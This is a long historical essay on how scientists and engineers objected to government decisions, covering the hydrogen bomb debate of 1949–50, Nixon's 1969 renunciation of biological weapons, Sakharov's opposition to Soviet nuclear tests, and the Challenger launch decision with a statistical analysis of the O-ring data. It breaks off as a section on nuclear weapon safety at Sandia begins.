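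Smyth argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead, and asked for an early review if new negotiations with the Soviets failed. Dean replied that renouncing the hydrogen bomb would risk giving the Soviets a monopoly, alarm Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. All five commissioners accepted that the Russians could probably develop the hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the Americans. They also accepted that by 1956 it might not let American forces destroy a much larger area than they could by making more atomic bombs.

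Strauss (1949) put his case separately on 25 November in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He argued that the United States had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy, that the Russians might have started years earlier and be nearly finished, and that a "government of atheists" would not give up a weapon on moral grounds. He asked for a programme of the highest priority and no longer mentioned an approach to Moscow.

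By then Truman had appointed a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. It met only twice, because the first meeting was so stormy that Acheson began carrying proposals between the other two instead. He also talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but could not see why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back. Meanwhile, Johnson sent Truman a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it.

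By 19 January 1950 Truman thought the chiefs' paper "made good sense". Newspapers were also beginning to report the secret debate, and he wanted to act before they forced him to. On 31 January the special committee met him to recommend going ahead, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. This account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, so the exact words are uncertain. Truman's approval of the chiefs' paper twelve days earlier is better evidence of when he made up his mind. Lilienthal was still objecting at the meeting, but Truman cut him short.

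The public announcement said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

### Why unanimity and eminence were not enough

Oppenheimer's committee could only advise. The commissioners had more power, because they normally decided on new types of weapon themselves after consulting the Defense Department. A majority of three opposed the Super. But the commissioners thought this decision so far-reaching that they had a duty to refer it to Truman, which reduced the majority's votes to advice. The referral may have made little difference, because the congressional committee on atomic energy was preparing to act, its chairman strongly favoured the bomb, and Truman would probably have had to settle the matter anyway.

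Secrecy deprived the objectors of allies. There was no public debate for them to join, and even senior officials lacked basic facts. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could not judge one of the majority's premises, that the existing stock was enough. The committee's members kept their advice to themselves, as instructed, while supporters of the Super lobbied. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief in its favour. Rabi later regretted that his side had left the lobbying to its opponents.

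Truman also asked about a point that the objectors had conceded, whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners had already told him that the Russians probably could, and the Joint Chiefs were arguing that restraint would be futile. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee argued instead that the United States would be safe without a hydrogen bomb even if the Russians had one.

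Fermi and Rabi came closer to answering him, because their proposal might have given the Russians a reason not to build the bomb. The essay in The New York Review of Books develops their idea into a ban on large fusion tests. Neither side could be sure that its weapon worked without a test, and each could detect the other's tests without sending inspectors. But nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, they did not press the idea, and no official studied it for the special committee. Truman had to choose between renouncing the bomb alone and going ahead, and the essay concludes that, of those two options, he was right to go ahead. Neither government asked the other about an alternative, although even the two commissioners who favoured the bomb had proposed doing so.

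### How much would waiting have cost?

In the 1970s York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He compared actual history with two imagined ones. In both, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and in August 1953, as in reality, explodes a bomb that uses some fusion. That bomb was far weaker than a true hydrogen bomb and probably no more powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb the Americans had tested in 1952. The United States detects the explosion and only then begins an all-out programme.

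| | Actual history | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out American programme begins | Early 1950 | After August 1953 | After August 1953 |
| First American hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

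The latest American date assumes the work would have taken about 33 months, as it did after Truman's decision. York expected it to go faster, because computers had improved and the booster programme would have continued. In the worst case, the Americans would have tested a hydrogen bomb between two months before the Soviets and five months after. York thought a gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, since it takes years after the first test to build a useful number of weapons, and the United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs.

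York's more optimistic scenario is weaker than his worst case. It assumes that the Soviets would have developed a hydrogen bomb more slowly without the American test of 1952 to spur them on and its fallout to study, but their equipment was probably not good enough to learn much from the fallout. This does not affect his worst case, which assumes they would have had the bomb as early as they really did.

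York also knew dates that nobody could have known in January 1950, when Strauss thought the Soviets might be close to finishing. The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical argument but points out that no president could have avoided severe political damage at home if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviets had then appeared to get ahead. A president who expected that would have considered delay much riskier than York did.

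Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, believed that nothing would have stopped Stalin from pursuing the weapon. He wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it. His account counts heavily against the majority's hope of setting an example, but it does not refute York's argument, because York assumed in both of his alternatives that the Soviets would carry on. York still hoped that delay would postpone the largest bombs until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, because both were more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He put the chance of success at much less than even, but thought the possible benefit justified a small risk.

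### The Teller–Ulam design and the 1952 test

When Truman made his decision, nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. Oppenheimer stopped opposing the programme. At his security hearing in 1954 he testified that the 1949 plan had made little technical sense, so it had been possible to argue against wanting the bomb even if it could work. He said the new design was "technically so sweet" that he could no longer argue about whether to develop it, only about what to do with it afterwards. An objection that rests on technical doubts can weaken when someone solves the technical problem, even if the danger is unchanged or, as in this case, closer.

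Oppenheimer still hoped to delay the first full test of the hydrogen bomb. In April 1952 Acheson set up a panel of consultants on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired. Its other members included Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The test, code-named Mike, was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election in which Truman was not a candidate. The panel proposed postponing it and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests.

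Bush told Acheson that it was wrong to hand the next president a more dangerous world that he had no say in creating. The panel added that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that a hydrogen bomb was possible and make them work harder on their own. It argued that the United States could safely wait because of its lead in atomic bombs, but could not go back once it had tested. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan at the State Department, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations.

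The panel had few allies left in the government. Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb had lost their influence since 1949, and others had changed their minds. In October, Acheson and the new Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, quickly dismissed the proposal at a National Security Council meeting. Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it, and Truman never saw the panel's request.

Even an attempt to delay the test by about two weeks failed. Truman wanted to keep the test out of the election and let it be known that he would not mind a postponement for technical reasons, but he would not order one. The Atomic Energy Commission sent one of its members to the Pacific test site to look for a technical reason to postpone. The weather forecast was favourable, and Mike exploded on schedule with a force of ten megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the first atomic bombs.

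The panel had more success with advice that did not require a delay. In its final report in January 1953, it urged the government to be more open with the public about nuclear weapons. Eisenhower, the new president, liked the idea, and his administration began planning a public information campaign called Operation Candor.

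## Biological weapons and nuclear tests: cautious advice accepted

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks, and would continue research only for defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the stocks and the ability to produce more, and the United States was still in an arms race with the Soviet Union.

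### Matthew Meselson's early papers

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against these weapons for six years. In the summer of 1963, the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, where an officer showed him a building for making anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why the Army wanted them, the officer said they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

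Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was the best possible reason not to develop them. Nuclear weapons cost so much that few countries could afford them, which suited the United States. If American scientists perfected a weapon that could kill as many people for far less money, weaker states could copy it.

He made this argument in papers for the agency. Its director suggested that the White House national security staff take up the question, but they replied that they were too busy. The Defense Department circulated a draft policy in December 1964 and the State Department circulated another in May 1965. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that neither paid enough attention to the spread of these weapons to other countries. In 1967 Meselson helped write a letter asking President Lyndon Johnson to review the policy. Another 5,000 scientists signed it, according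 to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), but the weapons programme continued.

### The 1969 review

When the Nixon administration took office in January 1969, American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and many people at home and abroad objected. On 30 April Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird sent a memo asking Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to start a review of chemical and biological weapons, because he thought the criticism would grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes this memo and the other main documents. Meselson testified about the weapons to a Senate committee also on 30 April (U.S. Senate, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, 1969), so Laird was probably not reacting to the testimony.

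Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Defense Department was late with its contribution and Kissinger extended the deadline to October. This gave outside scientists more time to send advice.

The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Nixon later abolished, finished its own study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed these recommendations in a memo to Kissinger on 22 October. DuBridge added that Nixon, if he agreed, should publicize the decision widely, because years of unclear policy had made people cynical.

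On 25 July Meselson and a Harvard colleague, Paul Doty, chaired a private conference on the subject. The 29 participants included Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, reported to Kissinger that the group saw little need for biological weapons. He also passed on a proposal from James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States give up the weapons unilaterally while reserving the right to answer a biological attack by any other means. Nixon made a similar decision four months later, although Wiggins would have ended research too.

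Meselson also had direct access to Kissinger. They had become friends at Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building. When they met by chance at Boston airport after Nixon's election, Kissinger asked what he should do about biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write some papers. Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, set out the case for ratifying a treaty that bans the first use of gas and germs in war. He reasoned about lethal germs in four steps:

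1. A light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill the people in several thousand square miles. But they would not die for days, and the disease might spread far beyond the target.
2. The United States might want such a weapon to deter a nuclear attack, by threatening to destroy the attacker's population. Its nuclear weapons already did this.
3. The country would therefore lose nothing by promising not to use germs first. Its main interest was to keep other countries from acquiring them.
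4. American tests and factories had made other countries less certain that nobody would use germs. A binding promise would reassure them and give them less reason to build their own.

The treaty allowed its members to keep stocks, so Nixon went further than this paper required.

### The Joint Chiefs' objections

In October National Security Council staff summarized the review for senior officials and listed four options: keep all biological weapons, keep only those meant to disable people temporarily, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence only. They wrote that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility", because they were unreliable, hard to control and probably redundant in a nuclear war. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option. Kissinger recommended it to Nixon on 17 November, with just enough offensive research to avoid technological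 surprise.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the weapons at a National Security Council meeting the next day. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. Wheeler admitted that nobody knew what the Soviets had. He argued that the American weapons helped deter a biological attack and that without them the United States would have to respond to one with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons. The programme cost only $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but would take two to three years to reopen if the government closed it.

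DuBridge doubted that the weapons would be any use for retaliation. He said that an attack might take two weeks to make people ill and a response another two, and that scientists did not know how far the germs would spread. Wheeler then gave way, saying that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence.

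He could give way because the chiefs were keeping what they valued more. Kissinger had recommended that the United States retain lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, including the stocks in Germany. Nixon agreed, and also let the forces in Vietnam use tear gas and herbicides. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dropped the term "chemical and biological warfare" and treated the two programmes separately, so officials could end one without appearing to weaken the other.

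Nixon rebuffed the generals, as Time's *Defense* reported, but his own defence secretary also disagreed with them.

### How much the scientists changed

The scientists' advice reached Kissinger early enough to influence the decision. It also matches part of the written record. The arguments Kissinger listed for Nixon included the nuclear deterrent and the uncertain effects of germs, both of which Meselson had stressed, but not the danger that weaker states would copy a cheap weapon.

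That danger may still have mattered. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker finds it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. In Tucker's view, Nixon's renunciation was meant to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons had little military use. Like Meselson, the planners could believe both that germs were deadly and that the United States did not need them.

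Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the day of the announcement and asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, according to White House notes of the call. He added that they had worked quietly, which made it hard for anyone to mobilize objections. The notes are contemporary evidence, but Kissinger was talking to a friend whose public support he wanted.

Nixon had his own reasons to agree. He could answer some of his critics without giving up much militarily, and he wanted the credit. Wampler describes how Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this. Meselson told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had little hesitation once the matter reached him. Laird had asked for the review, and every civilian agency came to favour the same option. It would therefore be too generous to credit Meselson above everyone else for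 the 1969 decision, as Ashton Carter, a former secretary of defense, has done for the later treaty against biological weapons. The scientists mainly gave a government that wanted to abandon these weapons a good argument for doing so.

Meselson may have had more influence on the next decision, which concerned toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The November announcement did not mention them. The United States had 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of toxin weapons. By Meselson's account, Kissinger proposed a compromise that would ban toxins made by organisms but allow the same substances if chemists made them. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper in January 1970 arguing for a complete ban, which Nixon chose in February.

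Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only the section on the President's credibility had mattered to Nixon. That section quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. The account is second-hand and more than fifty years old, and members of Congress had also complained about the omission. But if the account is accurate, Nixon preferred Meselson's option to that of his own national security adviser.

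### Andrei Sakharov's defeats

Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet bomb designer, objected from inside a weapons laboratory, in a country where he could not appeal to the press or the legislature. In 1958 he published a paper on the harm from radioactive fallout, and the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes how he also asked what moral and political conclusions followed from the numbers. In his memoirs, quoted on sakharov.space, he estimates 10,000 deaths for every megaton exploded in the atmosphere. The estimate assumes that even very small doses of radiation do some harm, spread over many generations.

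He also tried to show the government how it could manage without tests. According to a page of the memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he proposed that the Soviet Union not test for at least a year and that its designers modify their new devices so that the armed forces could in principle deploy them untested. Better computers and laboratory experiments would replace some of the explosions. The government resumed testing that autumn anyway, but later joined the United States and Britain in a longer pause.

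Nikita Khrushchev ended that pause in 1961. At a Kremlin meeting in July, which Time's *Sakharov* dates to the 10th, he told the weapons scientists that tests would resume. Only Sakharov objected openly, arguing that more tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security. Khrushchev replied angrily that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb in history, which Sakharov had helped to design.

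Khrushchev explained his reasons to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, on 6 September. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he defends the tests as a response to Western threats and says the Soviet Union had to use what science offered because nobody knew how the arms race would turn out. Sakharov's estimate of deaths from fallout did not address that concern.

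In 1962 Sakharov asked for much less. The two Soviet weapons laboratories had built similar devices, and he thought testing both was pointless. By his own account, he spent weeks trying to stop the second test, threatened to resign, and finally telephoned Khrushchev. The weapons ministry brought the test forward, and the bomb exploded before anyone intervened. According to sakharov.space, Sakharov stayed in the programme until July 1968, when the authorities declared him politically unreliable.

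### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Negotiators had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree about underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. The Americans wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviets regarded as spying.

Before the three nuclear powers met in Moscow in July 1963, Sakharov brought the minister for the weapons programme a colleague's suggestion that a treaty ban all tests except those underground. Such a treaty would prevent nearly all the fallout, and each side could detect violations from a distance. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

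Khrushchev had already turned down a ban on atmospheric tests that President Eisenhower proposed in April 1959. When President Kennedy made a similar offer in September 1961, Khrushchev insisted on a German peace treaty and complete disarmament first, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The Americans and the British proposed a partial ban again in August 1962.

Khrushchev's circumstances had changed by the summer of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war, relations with China were getting worse, and the Soviet Union had completed two large series of tests. Any of these could have led him to reconsider a proposal he already knew. Sakharov claimed only that his suggestion might have helped. Perhaps it did, because it came from a leading bomb designer and so implied that the laboratories could accept the restriction,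 but the treaty would quite possibly have followed without him.

### Why these proposals succeeded

Sakharov's record is unusually close to a controlled comparison, because the objector, the leader and the rival stayed the same while the outcome changed. In 1961 he appealed to the state's own interest, arguing that tests would yield little and harm security, and he lost. In 1962 he made a very limited request and lost again, so neither approach was enough by itself. The partial ban succeeded once Khrushchev wanted an agreement with the West. Khrushchev gave up little by accepting it, because his scientists could keep testing underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

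Meselson's main argument also stayed the same from 1963 to 1969. By 1969, biological weapons had become a political embarrassment, and a new president could drop them without giving up chemical or nuclear weapons. Both men succeeded when a leader already had reasons to agree and could adopt a limited measure that served his own country.

In 1949, opponents of the hydrogen bomb had also argued that the existing nuclear deterrent was enough. The Joint Chiefs rejected that argument, but in 1969 Wheeler accepted it for biological weapons in a single meeting. The military thought delay would do far less harm in 1969 than in 1949.

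Advice can be useful even before leaders have made up their minds, because an objector who loses may still leave behind a plan that someone else will need. When Khrushchev and Nixon became willing to act, each had a workable proposal that people had spent years developing.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union did not follow Nixon's example. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. It then secretly enlarged its programme, hiding much of the work behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on germs such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

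In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found their explanation plausible in the 1980s, but he later led an investigation in Russia that showed the wind had carried the spores from the plant. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992.

Two years later The New York Times (1994) still praised Nixon for acting just in time to avert an arms race based on genetic engineering, although he had kept only the United States out of it. Soviet scientists had used genetic engineering to make germs more resistant to drugs.

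Wampler suggests that the Soviets may have acted partly because they doubted that the United States had really stopped. They had some grounds for doubt, since the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. But Congress exposed this stock in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun, so the exposure cannot have caused the expansion.

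The Soviet programme is strong evidence against the hope that a rival will follow a good example. It also bears out Wheeler's warning that the United States could not verify what its enemy was doing. American restraint may have made cheating more attractive, since a secret arsenal would give the Soviets weapons that the United States lacked.

The Soviet expansion does not show that Nixon made a mistake. DuBridge's objection to retaliating with germs would have applied no matter how many the Soviets had, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons throughout. The Soviets might have built just as much, or more, if the American programme had continued. Nixon could act at once because he did not wait for a treaty. The Office of the Historian notes that the Senate ratified neither the 1925 agreement nor the 1972 convention during his first term.

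The 1969 decision worked as a unilateral step because the United States could tolerate Soviet cheating, so it is a poor precedent for cases where a rival that cheats would gain a decisive lead. Its effect on weaker states, which had worried Meselson from the start, is harder to judge. Iraq and South Africa both ran biological weapons programmes in the 1980s. Most countries that could have built such weapons did not, but they had reasons to abstain besides the American example.

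## Who must prove what: Challenger and nuclear weapon safety

Matthew Meselson and Andrei Sakharov spent years making their case to their governments, but the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had one evening. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986 they advised NASA not to launch the next morning because of the cold, but their managers reversed the advice that night. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

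NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but on the evening before Challenger's launch, the contractor's engineers had to show that it was not ready, and they could not. Robert Peurifoy, an engineer who wanted to make American nuclear weapons safer, could cite a written standard, and he got much of what he wanted, but it took sixteen years.

### The pressure to launch

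In 1985 NASA planned to reach 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990. It flew nine that year, and the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, from the official inquiry by the Rogers Commission, found that even nine had strained the agency. Fifteen were due in 1986. Two of these were to launch space probes in May, and missing the right alignment of the planets would delay them by a year. After its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology also blamed the drive towards 24 flights for putting pressure on NASA.

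The shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. But the testimony about the decision to launch Challenger concerns seals and schedules, not Ariane, and everyone with a key part in the decision swore that no outsider had pressed them to launch. Competition probably affected them mainly through the schedule.

Thiokol had been the only supplier of these boosters since 1973, so it had a more direct reason to worry about competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* reported that the company was negotiating a new contract when Challenger flew, and that NASA had said it would invite other firms to compete for later ones. NASA had announced its plan for a second supplier on 21 January, six days before the engineers gave their advice. The negotiations covered another 120 boosters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton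 Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition*, worth about $1 billion at $8 million to $9 million each.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them. Hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the shuttle. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said that using a cold O-ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. During the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F, and soot blew past the primary ring in two joints. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F.

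At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah began presenting their charts by telephone to NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, thought the data did not justify the engineers' conclusion. At some point he asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He later said people had taken the remark out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

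Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal the joint if the primary failed.

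When the call resumed at about eleven, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay until NASA officials told him it was not his concern. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Rogers Commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

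Thiokol could in effect stop the launch by repeating its first answer, because Hardy would not overrule the company. But Kilminster signed the company's launch documents, so the engineers could no longer stop the launch once he changed his mind.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The contract negotiations make this plausible. But witnesses said the managers' private discussion was about O-rings, not contracts, and Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him.

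### How the burden of proof shifted

Lund's own explanation was that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had instead tried and failed to find a way to prove to NASA that the motor would not work. He did not notice this change in what they had to prove until days later, though Boisjoly noticed it during the call. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern and he couldn't, although he had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings spring back into shape.

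The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved the seals would fail. Five of the six comparable joints held even on the fatal launch, so a proof that all six would fail would have been wrong.

The managers did have some evidence for launching. O-rings had sealed at 30°F in two tests, though not in a real joint. Soot had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so warmth did not guarantee a good seal. And 53°F was only the coldest temperature at which anyone had launched, not a proven limit. The evidence left the question open, which would normally have been a reason to wait, but that evening the managers treated it as a reason to launch.

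The next morning, managers at Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that they could not assure a safe flight because they feared that ice on the launch pad might damage the orbiter. NASA did not treat this as a recommendation against launching. The Commission agreed that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous, but added that NASA seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident. But the official who ran the meeting with Rockwell had not taken part in the call about the O-rings, so Mulloy and Hardy were not the only ones at NASA who reasoned this way.

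The engineers might have won the argument if there had been a clear written temperature limit. McDonald argued that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold. NASA's launch rules contained no temperature limit for the joints. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' limit.

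### What the flight record showed

The managers who discussed temperature that night compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Temperatures on those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern in the damage. *Case study*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows that a trend line through these flights is flat, but a line through all the flights slopes clearly, with more damage at lower temperatures.

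The Rogers Commission made the same comparison with simple counts. O-rings suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 1 in 300

This calculation needs only a pocket calculator, although someone first had to think of counting the undamaged flights.

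In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the 23 earlier flights for which there were data. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits a model of this kind to their data:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156t))

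Here t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and p is the chance of damage to each of the six primary O-rings in the joints between segments. At 31°F, the joint temperature when Challenger launched, the expression in brackets is 5.085 − 3.584 = 1.501, which makes p about 0.82. At 60°F it is −1.851, and p is about 0.14.

| Temperature | Chance of damage to each O-ring | Expected number damaged, out of six | Chance of damage to at least one |
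|---|---|---|---|
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 | Over 99% |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 | 84% |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 | 58% |
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 | 15% |

The last column assumes that the rings fail independently. The figures for 31°F also depend on the curve keeping its shape 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* uses a similar model and estimates a 95 percent chance of erosion per joint at 31°F, with a range of 50 to 100 percent.

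Damage to an O-ring is much less serious than the loss of a shuttle, since several damaged rings had still held. Dalal and his colleagues estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. These estimates are less certain than those for ring damage, because no secondary ring had failed in flight and nobody knew how likely such a failure was.

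Even so, the estimates suggest that NASA should have waited. A warmer day would have reduced the risk of disaster by about 11 percentage points, and the futility argument did not apply because Ariane could not have caused the same harm to Challenger's crew. Waiting was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew would be more than about nine times as bad as the delay. The accident stopped shuttle flights for 32 months, and an 11 percent chance of that is an expected delay of three and a half months. That is longer than a wait until early April, even without counting the loss of seven lives and a spacecraft.

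Mulloy's fear of waiting until April was probably exaggerated. A 53°F limit would not have stopped any of the previous 24 launches, several of them in winter, because 53°F was the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

Under NASA's usual rule, the engineers' warning that the flight was outside all previous experience should have been enough. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, assumed that they had to prove the danger, and argued that they had the data they needed but displayed it badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* defends the engineers, who had a few hours to prepare, and accuses Tufte of judging them without being sure of the facts.

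### Normalized danger or a knowing gamble?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained NASA's acceptance of damaged seals as the "normalization of deviance". According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she meant that people at NASA gradually came to see abnormal events as normal as they worked under production pressure and closely followed rules and hierarchy.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. NASA kept flying, and engineers worked out how much erosion a joint could tolerate. By 1984 they predicted erosion of at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, so the margin was about 5 percent. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in the booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches. Marshall responded with a formal constraint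 on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights.

A harsher view is that the managers knew the danger and gambled. Engineers at Marshall had criticized the joint since 1977, and one memo warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". In February 1985, an 18-page briefing discussed the effect of cold, but the version that reached NASA's top managers was one page long and didn't mention temperature. Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer.

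*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, argues that the Commission oversimplified. It describes managers who had seen the motor pass many tests and sincerely believed that the joints were safe. NASA had a reason to defend its staff, but records from long before the accident support this account. In one review after another, managers wrote that the damage was acceptable.

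Vaughan's explanation fits those years well, but it fits the last evening less well. Managers had justified earlier flights by saying that the damage was within past experience. On 27 January the engineers told them that this flight was outside it, and the managers went ahead anyway. Nothing in their testimony suggests that they expected to lose the shuttle. They seem to have trusted a run of successes too much. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. But even if one flight in ten were fatal on average, there would be an 8 percent chance of 24 successes in a row.

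### Robert Peurifoy's campaign at Sandia

A safety limit is easier to agree on before anyone has a launch to protect. The United States set limits of this kind for nuclear weapons in 1968, after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland that January. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. A committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission then specified the highest acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion:

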